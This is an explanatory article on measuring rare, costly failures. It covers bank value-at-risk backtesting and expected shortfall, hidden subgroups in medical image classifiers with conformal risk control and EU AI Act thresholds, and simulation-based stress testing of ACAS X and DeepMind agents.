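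UBS attributes the exceptions mainly to extreme market movements and to hedges that stopped moving in line with the positions they were meant to protect. The model was also slow to react because of how it calculated VaR. It applied the price changes of the past five years to the bank's current positions and ranked the resulting gains and losses. In a list of about 1,250 days, 99% VaR is roughly the 13th-worst result. After five calm years, that loss is small, and each new bad day moves VaR by only one place in the ranking.

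In its 1996 document, the Basel Committee anticipated that a sudden change in market behaviour could cause many exceptions for a single reason, and it let supervisors respond more mildly in extraordinary circumstances. That is reasonable for judging the modellers, but for a bank's creditors, 50 large losses with one cause are no less serious than 50 with separate causes.

### Why the number of exceptions is not enough

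A loss counts as one exception whether it exceeds VaR by 1% or by a factor of 100. The Basel Committee says that larger overshoots should cause more concern, but their size does not affect the bank's zone. The penalty also stops growing at ten exceptions, so a bank with 50 has the same multiplier of 4 as a bank with ten.

UBS's average one-day VaR was CHF 133 million in 2008. If VaR was near that average on the 50 days when losses exceeded it (exceptions), those losses totaled at least about CHF 6.7 billion and could have been higher. The count of exceptions also covers only the positions that remained in the test. UBS removed its illiquid US mortgage positions from VaR at the start of 2008, and it removed student-loan securities from regulatory VaR and the backtest in the second quarter. Average VaR was lower than in 2007, partly because of such changes, while exceptions rose by more than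 two-thirds. UBS reported a net loss of CHF 20.9 billion for the year.

A trader can also take large risks without affecting VaR. Suppose a desk sells insurance against a crash that happens on one trading day in 1,000. It collects a premium on the other 999 days, so the position on its own has no loss at the 99% level. In 78% of years there is no crash, and a year with one crash has one exception, well inside the green zone. The VaR and the number of exceptions would be the same even if the payout were ten times the bank's capital.

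### Heavy tails

How much this matters depends on how quickly large losses become rarer. In the simplest heavy-tailed model, the probability that a loss X exceeds x is x^(−a), for x of at least 1. A smaller a means a heavier tail. If a is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite. If a is greater than 1, the share of the expected loss that comes from extreme cases follows in three steps:

- The expected loss is a/(a − 1).
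- Setting x^(−a) = 1/n gives the loss exceeded once in n cases, which is n^(1/a).
- Losses beyond a level L contribute a/(a − 1) × L^(−(a−1)) to the expected loss. With L = n^(1/a), their share of the total is n^(−(a−1)/a).

The table gives the results for n = 10,000.

| a | Expected loss | Loss exceeded once in 10,000 cases | Share of expected loss beyond it | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 22 | 0.2% | finite |
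| 2 | 2 | 100 | 1% | infinite |
| 1.5 | 3 | 464 | 4.6% | infinite |
| 1.25 | 5 | 1,585 | 16% | infinite |
| 1.1 | 11 | 4,329 | 43% | infinite |

A test of 10,000 independent cases has a 37% chance of containing no loss beyond the level in the third column. If a = 1.1, a test with no such loss has no cases from the part of the distribution that accounts for 43% of the expected loss.

When a is 2 or less, the variance is infinite. The average still approaches the expected loss as the test grows, but slowly and in jumps, because a single new case can outweigh thousands of earlier ones. A tester can always calculate a finite standard error from the sample, but there is no finite true value for it to estimate.

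### Robust averages

Statisticians have developed estimates of the mean that a few extreme values cannot distort. To compute one of these, the median of means, a tester splits the cases into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails* (Holland and Haress, 2020) lists this and three similar methods, each with a guarantee that requires finite variance. For n cases and a true standard deviation of σ, the error of the median of means exceeds 3.3σ√((1 + ln(1/δ))/n) with probability at most δ.

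The guarantee is valid but of little use when the errors that matter are rare. Take 100,000 cases from the first section's two-cost example, with one catastrophe among them, and split them into three blocks, the number the method prescribes for 95% confidence. Two blocks average about 0.01 and the third about 30, so the median of means is 0.01. The ordinary average is 10.01, which happens to equal the true mean. The median of means is therefore too low by 10, but the guarantee still holds because it allows an error of about 66.

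The guarantees are weaker without finite variance. In *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance*, Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky (2023) study losses X for which only the average of |X|^(1+ε) is finite, with ε between 0 and 1. They call the ordinary average unreliable for such losses and use a robust average that gives extreme values less influence. Its error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−ε/(1+ε)), where n is the number of cases. Halving the bound takes four times as many cases when the variance is finite (ε = 1) and eight times as many when ε = 0.5. With a = 1.25, ε has to be below 0.25, and halving the bound takes more than 32 times as many. The bound also depends on an upper limit for the average of |X − μ|^(1+ε), where μ is the expected loss, and the tester has to get that limit from a source other than the sample.

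Refining the average cannot reveal rare losses that are missing from the test, because an estimate depends only on the sample and the tester's assumptions. If two models produce identical test losses, any method with the same assumptions gives them the same estimate, even if one model also has catastrophic losses that did not occur in the test. Robust averages can keep one extreme value from dominating a model's training, but in a test for costly errors that value may be the most important result.

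### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall, often called conditional value-at-risk or CVaR, accounts for the size of large losses. At the 99% level, it is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, whereas VaR is the loss at which that 1% begins. For normally distributed losses centred on zero, expected shortfall at this level is only 15% higher than VaR. In the heavy-tailed model above, it is a/(a − 1) times VaR, which is 1.5 times for a = 3 and 11 times for a = 1.1. The desk that insures against crashes has no VaR at the 99% level, but crashes make up a tenth of its worst 1% of days, so its expected shortfall includes a tenth of the payout.

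The usual estimate of expected shortfall is the average of the sample losses that exceed VaR. At the 99% level, a year of trading includes only two or three days with such losses. Similarly, a test set of 10,000 cases can be expected to include about one case from the worst 1 in 10,000.

### Extrapolating from the largest losses

Peaks-over-threshold estimation uses moderately large losses to estimate the size of the rarest. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, describe the standard version and its weaknesses. It works as follows:

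1. Choose a threshold u that is well below the level of interest, so that a fair number of losses exceed it.
2. Subtract u from each of those losses. The remainders are the excesses.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses. It gives the probability that an excess is larger than y as (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where ξ describes how heavy the tail is and σ sets its scale. A theorem from the 1970s shows that, for nearly all common distributions, excesses over a high enough threshold come close to this form.
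4. Calculate s, the share of losses above u divided by the share in the tail of interest. VaR is then u + (σ/ξ)(s^ξ − 1), and expected shortfall is u + (σ/(1 − ξ))(1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ).

In the simple model, ξ is 1/a. The variance is infinite when ξ is 0.5 or more, and expected shortfall is infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 losses exceed a threshold of 10, and the fit gives ξ = 0.5 and σ = 5. For the worst 1 in 10,000 cases, s is 500, VaR is 224 and expected shortfall is 447. With ξ = 0.6 and the same σ, expected shortfall would be 869. An error of 0.1 in ξ is quite possible, since its standard error with 500 excesses is about 0.07.

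Raising the threshold leaves fewer excesses and so increases the random error. With 50 excesses, the standard error is about 0.21. Lowering the threshold reduces the random error but introduces bias, because the fit then includes less extreme losses, and the generalized Pareto form is accurate only far out in the tail. Troop and colleagues estimate this bias and subtract it, which allows a lower threshold and makes the results more stable. In their simulations, the corrected estimator clearly outperformed the alternatives.

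The correction still assumes that the rarest losses lie on the same curve as the moderately large ones. This is plausible when both come from movements in the same prices, but much less so when the largest losses have a separate cause, such as fraud by a trader. Testers also cannot fit a curve to the tail if every error they observe costs the same.

### Can expected shortfall be backtested?

When regulators considered replacing VaR with expected shortfall, critics objected that nobody could backtest expected shortfall. They relied on a 2011 result by the statistician Tilmann Gneiting. Squared error can be used to judge forecasts of an average, because the true average gets the best score in the long run. A similar score exists for VaR, but Gneiting showed that none exists for expected shortfall.

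A small example shows why no score for expected shortfall alone can always favour the correct forecast. Portfolio A loses 10 every day. Portfolio B loses 20 on 0.5% of days and nothing on the rest. At the 99% level, both have an expected shortfall of 10. If a coin toss decides each day which portfolio the bank holds, a quarter of the worst 1% of days have a loss of 20 and the rest have a loss of 10, so expected shortfall is 12.5. If a suitable score existed, 10 would score best for both A and B, and therefore also for the mixture, where the correct forecast is 12.5.

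Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely replied in 2014 that such a score is necessary for ranking rival forecasts but not for testing one model. Their argument leads to a simple test in which the bank divides its loss on each exception by the expected shortfall it had forecast, then adds up the results at the end of the year. For a correct model at the 99% level, the total over 250 days averages 2.5, the same as the expected number of exceptions. A loss of five times the forecast adds 5 to the total, so the total reflects the size of the losses as well as their number. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel later showed that a score does exist for VaR and expected shortfall as a pair, so forecasts of the pair can also be ranked.

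The reply seems right, and the original objection confused two tasks. But the test is still weak when tails are heavy. With a = 1.25, half of all exceptions count for less than 0.35, so most years have a low total even though the long-run average is 2.5. A low total is therefore poor evidence that the forecast is high enough. To decide when a high total is suspicious, the tester also needs the model's whole forecast of losses beyond VaR, which is the part with the least data to support it.

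As a compromise, the Basel Committee's newer rules base capital on expected shortfall at the 97.5% level but still judge models by counting VaR exceptions. For normally distributed losses, expected shortfall at 97.5% is almost the same as VaR at 99%. The committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* extends backtesting to individual trading desks, where gains elsewhere in the bank are less likely to hide a problem.

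### Stress tests

A stress test starts from an event instead of a probability. The tester specifies the event, such as a collapse in house prices followed by a run on certain securities, and calculates what the bank would lose. In 2008, UBS put less weight on VaR and more on stress tests. Each of its new scenarios began with a large shock in one market that set off further shocks in others. UBS also ran targeted tests on the portfolios it was most concerned about.

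Stress tests can include events that did not occur in the model's five years of data, and they measure the size of a loss directly. They can also assume that hedges fail, which UBS's historical data gave little reason to expect. But they do not help to estimate how likely a scenario is. A scenario that would cost a bank $20 billion adds $200 million to the expected annual loss if it happens once a century and $2 billion if it happens once a decade.

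A stress test cannot give an upper limit on losses either. UBS warns that real market movements may be larger than those in its scenarios, which are chosen based on what management considers plausible. It does not publish its stress test results because banks use different scenarios, so comparing results between banks could be highly misleading.

Supervisory stress tests remove that last problem by giving all large banks the same scenario. In the United States, the Federal Reserve specifies a severe recession, with paths for unemployment, house prices and share prices, and adds a sudden market shock for banks with large trading businesses. It estimates each bank's losses with its own models and uses the estimates to set part of the bank's capital requirement. A good result shows that the bank would have enough capital in that recession if the Fed's models are right. It doesn't show that the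 bank would survive a different crisis or how likely the bank is to fail.

The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized changes on 30 September that are meant to make its stress test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. When the model behind such a test is published, outsiders can find its mistakes, but banks can also find the positions whose losses it underestimates and buy more of them.

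### The market-risk rules in 2026

The Basel Committee adopted its new trading rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, in January 2016 and published a revised version in January 2019. Canada and Japan have put the rules into effect, but by mid-2026 the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States had not.

The European Union has postponed the rules twice and is due to apply them from 1 January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), adopted on 4 June, softens them until the end of 2029. Banks may run their internal models weekly instead of daily, and banks whose capital requirement would rise can apply a multiplier that offsets the increase. The Commission softened the rules mainly because EU banks compete with banks elsewhere, especially in the United States, so the change is not evidence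 that the original requirement was too high.

For three years, the regulation also suspends the consequences of failing the profit and loss attribution test, which the Commission will use only for monitoring. The test checks whether each desk's profits and losses in the risk model match those in the bank's own accounts. A desk that fails would normally have to use the regulator's standard formula, but the Commission found that desks were failing even where their models might not be at fault. The 1996 backtest also flags sound models fairly often, though its yellow zone lets a bank contest the result.

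The United Kingdom's new rules start on 1 January 2027, but those on internal models start a year later, according to KPMG's *Basel 3.1*. Banks can keep using their existing models until 2028 (A&O Shearman, *Draft Capital Requirements Regulation (Market Risk Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026*). On 19 June 2026, the regulator opened a consultation on how the model performance tests should work.

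US agencies published a new proposal on 19 March 2026, their second full attempt. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* describes a move away from internal models toward more standardized calculations. The market-risk rules would cover the largest and most international banks, and others with at least $5 billion in trading assets and liabilities or a tenth of their assets in trading. In May, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) pointed out that the proposal had no implementation deadline, which makes it hard for banks' risk teams to get the money to prepare.

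## Medical image classifiers and hidden subgroups

A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different and carry different risks, so a model may do badly on one kind while scoring well overall. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A hospital can check for it by testing the model on each group separately, but only if someone has recorded which patients belong to which group.

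Their main example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. They tested a neural network that another researcher had trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through the network's errors and noticed that many of the cases it had missed showed no drain. He then sorted the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they showed a drain.

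| Pneumothorax cases | Share of cases | AUC | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.87 | not given |
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |

AUC is the probability that the network gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If all three AUCs used the same healthy patients for comparison, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91. The published AUCs therefore probably used different comparison patients, but the gap between the two groups is far too large for that alone to explain.

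A pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. The network did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. This did not show in the overall score because four-fifths of the cases already had a chest drain.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) tested whether such models use the drain as a shortcut. On CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays, a model's performance on pneumothorax differed between men and women (p < 0.001). When the researchers balanced the data by whether patients had drains, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1), though some gap may have remained. This suggests that drains caused much of the gap, which an audit comparing only men and women would not have shown.

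Models can also do worse on a group simply because its cases are rare or hard to see. A hip-fracture model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the cases but, by these figures, about seven of the twelve misses. The groups are small, though, and four misses among 38 subtle fractures are compatible with a true miss rate from 3% to 25%.

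### Audits in 2026

Newer models have the same problem as the old networks in these experiments. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) audited general-purpose and medically adapted models that give text answers to questions about images. It found that good overall accuracy can hide a collapse in accuracy on particular diagnoses.

The audit also addressed two weaknesses of earlier audits. The labels in ChestX-ray14 came from written radiology reports, and nobody had checked them image by image, so a model's apparent miss may be an error in the label. The researchers therefore repeated their main test on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax. They also gave each demographic group the same mix of diagnoses, because a model can seem biased against a group that merely has harder cases.

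*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that medical audits still usually divide patients by recorded attributes. These audits cannot find failures that depend on unrecorded factors, such as a subtle difference in how a machine acquired the image.

### Why overall accuracy barely changes

If a dangerous condition accounts for 0.5% of cases, a random test set of 10,000 contains about 50 of them. A classifier that misses 40% of them makes 20 errors, which lower its overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. For a classifier with about 95% accuracy, the standard error on a test of this size is also about 0.2 points, so a drop that small could easily be chance.

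Scoring the 50 cases separately reveals the problem but measures it only roughly, since 20 misses are compatible with true miss rates from 26% to 55%. A test set of 1,000 would contain about five such cases, and a classifier that misses 40% of them would have an 8% chance of getting all five right.

### Stratified and enriched test sets

A stratified test set contains a chosen number of cases from each group, or stratum. An enriched test set contains a larger share of cases from a rare group than the patient population does. Testers can recover the overall error rate by multiplying each group's error rate by its true share of patients and adding the results.

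A hypothetical classifier misses 40% of the dangerous cases and errs on 5% of the others. The table compares 10,000 random cases with an enriched set of 1,000 dangerous cases and 9,000 others.

| | Random test set | Enriched test set |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases | about 50 | 1,000 |
| Standard error of their miss rate | 6.9 points | 1.5 points |
| Expected error rate before reweighting | 5.2% | 8.5% |
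| Expected error rate after reweighting | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Standard error of the overall rate | 0.22 points | 0.23 points |

The reweighted rate is 0.995 × 5% + 0.005 × 40%, or about 5.2%. Enrichment makes the estimate for the dangerous group more than four times as precise, with almost no loss of precision in the overall estimate. Importance sampling applies the same correction when testers choose a separate sampling probability for each case.

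The weighted error rate depends on accurate group shares and representative sampling within each group. If the dangerous group makes up 1% of patients instead of an assumed 0.5%, its contribution to the overall error rate doubles. If the hospital fills the group with textbook examples from a teaching archive, weighting cannot make up for the missing difficult cases. Testers also have to recalculate the proportion of alarms that are correct using the true prevalence of the disease, because a test set with extra sick patients makes that proportion higher than it will be in use.

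How many cases each group should get depends on the purpose of the test:

- To estimate the expected loss precisely, testers make each group's number of cases proportional to its true share times the standard deviation of its losses. If all errors cost the same, the dangerous group in the example should get about 1% of the cases. If missing one of its cases costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary error, it should get 92%.
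- To bound the loss from one group, they can use the rule of three. If the group has a true share w, each miss costs C and the permitted loss per patient is t, they need about 3wC/t cases without a miss. With w = 0.5%, C = 1,000 and t = 0.01, that is 1,500 cases. A random sample would need about 300,000 patients to include that many.

The first rule can wrongly assign no cases to a group, because its standard deviations usually come from a small pilot test and a group with no errors in the pilot has an estimated standard deviation of zero. Testers can avoid this by using an upper confidence bound on the group's error rate instead of the observed rate. Both rules also need a number for the harm each error does, which doctors can estimate roughly by grading errors for severity.

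### Finding subgroups that nobody has labelled

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to identify the subgroups. In schema completion, experts list the subgroups in advance and label them in the test set. The team used this method to get the hip-fracture results, and a professional body could make such a list standard. However, the list covers only the subgroups the experts think of, and a new treatment can make it obsolete. In error auditing, an expert looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, as Oakden-Rayner did with the drains. This takes less labour, but a dangerous subgroup may be too rare for the expert to notice.

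The third way is to let an algorithm group the cases. K-means, a standard clustering method, grouped the images by the internal features that the network had computed for each one. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of the cases in a cluster with many errors had chest drains, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. An auditor would probably have spotted that difference.

The same method failed on MURA, a collection of bone X-rays labelled only as normal or abnormal. The model's AUC was 0.91 overall, but 0.98 on images with metal implants and 0.76 on images with degenerative joint disease. Yet implants appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%. Clustering can only separate groups that differ in the model's features. As *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* notes, training makes networks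 insensitive to irrelevant variations in an image, so the model's features may contain little information about the cause of a failure.

Later methods usually define an error slice as a group whose average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a set margin. *GH-ESD* (2025) argues that such fixed groups are sensitive to noise, and instead checks whether errors become steadily more common the more closely images match a suspected cause. Noise is a serious problem for any search. If a model has a true error rate of 5% everywhere and testers examine 100 separate groups of 50 cases, there is about a 70% chance that at least one group will show an error rate of 14% or more. Testers therefore need to confirm a suspicious group on new cases.

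Published success rates come mostly from experiments in which researchers already know the failing group. *CB-SLICE* (2026) measured how many of the ten most typical images in each discovered slice belonged to the known group. It beat an earlier method, GEORGE, by up to about 65 percentage points on Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds against land or water backgrounds. K-means did poorly, probably because it forms clusters without using the model's errors. Spotlight, which searches for high losses but does not distinguish well between kinds of failure, also did poorly. *CB-SLICE* works only on models that make predictions through a set of named concepts, which rules out most classifiers already in use.

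These benchmarks also have faults. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) examined dcbench, which offers 886 combinations of a trained model and data containing groups on which the model supposedly underperforms. On some of those groups, the model did better than it did overall. A method that recovers these groups scores well without finding a failure. Even a high score on a well-made benchmark would not show how many unknown subgroups remain in a hospital's data, so a search that finds none is weak evidence that none exist.

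### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

A tester who has found a weak subgroup may be able to reduce its misses by lowering the score at which the classifier raises an alarm. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for choosing such a threshold so that the average loss stays below a target α:

1. Collect n labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
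2. Define a loss with a known maximum B that never rises as the threshold becomes more conservative. Missed diagnoses qualify, because a classifier that raises more alarms never misses more patients.
3. Calculate the average calibration loss R at each threshold.
4. Choose the least conservative threshold at which (n/(n + 1)) × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The left side of the inequality is the average loss over n + 1 cases, where the extra case is the next patient, whose unknown loss is set to the worst possible value. If that patient comes from the same population as the others, any of the n + 1 cases was equally likely to be the new one. A threshold that keeps the average loss below α therefore also keeps the new patient's expected loss below α. The method needs no assumption about how the classifier works or what its scores mean.

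For example, a hospital could calibrate on 999 patients with untreated pneumothorax, count each miss as a loss of 1 and set a target of 5%. The rule allows 49 misses, since (49 + 1)/1,000 = 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut. They defined the loss as the share of a polyp's pixels that the model missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the average loss was 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

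Strict targets require many cases. Even if R is zero, the rule requires B/(n + 1) ≤ α, so n must be at least B/α − 1. With B = 1, a target of 0.001 requires 999 cases with no losses. With fewer cases, the rule selects the most conservative setting, which here means an alarm for every patient. The minimum grows roughly in proportion to B, so a largest loss of 1,000 raises it to 999,999.

In the two-cost example from the first section, B is 1,000,000, and a target of 10 requires at least 99,999 cases with no loss. The rule of three required about 300,000 cases for the same limit because it gives 95% confidence in one particular result, whereas conformal risk control guarantees only that the loss will be within the limit on average.

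### What the guarantee leaves out

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that this average covers the random choice of calibration cases as well as the next patient. Each hospital has only one calibration set, which may by chance contain unusually easy cases. Suppose a hospital calibrates on 999 sick patients with a target miss rate of 0.001, and sets the threshold just low enough to catch them all. If the scores have no ties, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 0.001 and a 5% chance that it is above 0.003.

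The guarantee also doesn't limit the risk of a miss for any single patient. Someone with a faint pneumothorax may be almost certain to get a false all-clear even though the average miss rate meets the target. Nor does it limit the miss rate within a subgroup. If 80% of cases have already been treated, a classifier that misses 1% of treated patients and 21% of untreated ones has an average miss rate of 5%.

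If the hospital knows the subgroups, it can set a target for each. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it can meet several targets at once by calculating a threshold for each and applying the most conservative one. Each subgroup needs its own calibration cases, at least 999 for a target of 0.001. This approach does not protect hidden subgroups.

A change in the population also weakens the guarantee. Let d be the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the old and new populations. The average loss can exceed the target by as much as B × d. If B = 1 and the target is 0.001, a d of only 0.01 could raise the average loss to 0.011.

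Reweighting can restore the guarantee if the hospital knows how the population has changed. It multiplies each calibration loss by the ratio of that case's frequency in the new population to its frequency in the old one. But large weights raise the largest possible loss, so the hospital needs more calibration cases. If a subgroup grows from 0.5% to 10% of patients, its cases get a weight of 20, and the minimum number of calibration cases for a target of 0.001 rises from 999 to 19,999.

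Finally, the rule can fail completely if the loss sometimes rises as the threshold becomes more conservative, as happens when the loss includes a penalty for false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct cases in which the average loss comes arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. They address this by replacing each loss with the highest loss at that threshold or any more conservative one, which is useful only if the loss hardly ever rises. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original guarantee depends on how stable the chosen threshold is when one case is added or removed, so other sufficiently stable procedures can also control risk.

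### Testing thresholds in the EU AI Act

Conformal risk control leaves the choice of α to the user, and so does European law. Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets risk management rules for developers of high-risk systems and will apply to most medical devices that use AI. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires developers to test a system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The article does not specify a metric, error rate or confidence level.

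Article 9 requires developers to judge the residual risk acceptable for each hazard as well as for the whole system. A developer who tested the pneumothorax network only against an overall AUC would struggle to meet that requirement if someone had listed missed untreated patients as a hazard. The article covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and it requires developers to consider people under 18 and other vulnerable groups. It does not require them to search for unlabelled clinical subgroups, although they must take account of new risks that appear in data from actual use.

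The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, delays these duties. For AI in products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and manufacturers can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A classifier with a hidden weakness could therefore stay in use in private clinics for years without meeting Article 9, though medical device law would still apply.

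Industry associations lobbied for medical devices to follow device law alone, and Parliament proposed a change in that direction. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the final compromise rejected that change, and only a narrow category of self-certified devices may avoid the high-risk rules. However, the Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where device law already gives equal or better protection, and lets it limit the matching duties in the AI Act, including those in Article 9.

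A separate reform of device law could go further. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that the Commission's proposal would stop the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's public health committee backed removing duplicate requirements and asked the Commission to draft tailored rules for AI devices, as caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. The reform is not yet law, and its effect on testing will depend on whether the tailored rules keep the duty to set thresholds in advance.

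## Trained agents and collision avoidance in simulation

Engineers with a simulator can create rare situations on demand instead of waiting for them to occur. Aviation depends on simulation to test collision avoidance systems, which tell pilots to climb or descend in the last minute before a possible collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of mid-air collisions for jet transport aircraft at about one per 650 million flight hours. At today's 75 million hours a year, that is about one collision every nine years, far too few to compare two versions of the software.

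Large aircraft today must carry TCAS, a collision avoidance system that follows rules written by experts. Its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), looks up its advice in a numerical table. To fill the table, engineers assign a large penalty to a collision and a much smaller one to an alert. A computer then works backward from the moment of collision to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. The US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, after years of testing in simulation.

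### Simulated encounters

The traffic in these simulations comes from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave near one another. Engineers built the model from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. It includes how variables depend on each other, such as how aircraft tend to fly faster at higher altitudes. To create an encounter, the simulator draws starting positions and speeds for two aircraft, then draws their movements step by step, with each step depending on the last.

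A failure rate from a simulator means little without a description of the encounters simulated. Testers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) quotes results from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. In about 6 million encounters from the national model, the rate was 1.7 per 10,000 with ACAS X and 2.2 with TCAS. In another set of 100,000 encounters, the rates were 187 and 411 per 10,000. ACAS X did better on both sets, but its rate was more than 100 times higher on the second.

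### Searching for the most probable failure

Nearly all encounters in random simulation end safely. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most probable path to a failure. Probability matters because almost any system will fail under some sequence of events. For example, a car that swerves into oncoming traffic at the last moment will cause a crash whatever the other car's software does.

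Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X while the Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. The search works by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward:

1. The simulator draws the start of an encounter and keeps it fixed.
2. At each step, the search program chooses what the pilots do next. The simulator returns the probability density of that choice under the encounter model.
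3. The program's reward for the step is the logarithm of the density. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so a higher total means a more probable path.
4. At the end, the program gets a bonus for a near mid-air collision. If there was none, it loses points according to how far apart the aircraft stayed.
5. The program repeats the encounter many times and concentrates on the choices that have scored well.

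The prototype was a compiled program whose internal state the team could not read or set directly. The search therefore chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. It could return to any earlier point by restarting the encounter and replaying the same seeds.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulated flights for each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18. In a separate comparison, random simulation with the same computing time found none. Most of the failures combined several unlucky events. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an alert, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot turned or dived unusually hard, or briefly flew against the advice before following it. The team judged these cases extremely unlikely in practice.

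The search also found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Some of these had a more troubling cause. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. With three aircraft, all three could receive conflicting messages from the other two. The system then told them all to keep the same vertical rate, and they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS.

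A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and searches for encounters in which only one fails. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because the system is designed to alert later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary warnings, which leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

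### Why a list of failures is not a failure rate

The 18% is the share of encounters in which the search found a failure. The search program controlled the pilots and had 2,000 attempts at each encounter, and it would probably have found more failures with more attempts. In ordinary simulation with the same encounter model, a later version of ACAS X failed in fewer than 0.02% of encounters.

The density of the best path doesn't give a failure rate. The path with the altitude crossing had a density of 5.3 × 10^-18, but a tester must integrate density over a range of paths to get a probability. The failure rate is the total probability of all paths that end in a failure, and the search returns only the best one it finds. If the search finds no failures, there may be none, or it may have missed them.

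The search also cannot find a failure that the simulator excludes. Lee and colleagues assumed noiseless sensors and pilots who always follow the system's advice after a short delay. Searching their simulator would therefore not have produced the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, which happened after one crew followed air traffic control instead of contradictory advice from TCAS.

### Learning from weaker agents

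The search for ACAS X failures started over with each encounter. When the system under test was trained by machine learning, failures recorded during training can guide the search. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind used such records in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* to test two simple simulated agents. One drove a car around a randomly shaped track and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose, and failed if the body fell.

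The finished humanoid agent typically failed once in 110,000 episodes, so running it many times would produce very few failures for training a second model to predict which starting conditions make it fail. Even a test as long as the agent's training, about 300,000 episodes, would yield only about three failures.

DeepMind's researchers trained the predictor on episodes from earlier versions of the agent, which failed much more often. They did not need to collect extra data, because the agent had already produced these episodes during training. For each episode, the predictor received the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, and it learned to estimate the probability of failure.

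This works best if the same starts are harder for every version of the agent. Suppose the failure probability is g × h, where g depends on the start and h on the version. A version that fails 100 times as often provides 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. The predictor may get h badly wrong for the finished agent, but this doesn't change how it ranks the starts, because h is the same for all of them.

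To find a failure, the tester draws 1,000 starts for the driver, or 10,000 for the humanoid, and runs the agent only from the one that the predictor rates most dangerous. If the agent succeeds, the tester draws a new batch. Across five separately trained agents for each task, the median number of episodes to find a failure was 5 for the driver, compared with 1,000 for random testing, and 33 for the humanoid, compared with 110,000. The time saving was smaller because the predictor also had to be trained. With that training included, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for the driver and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

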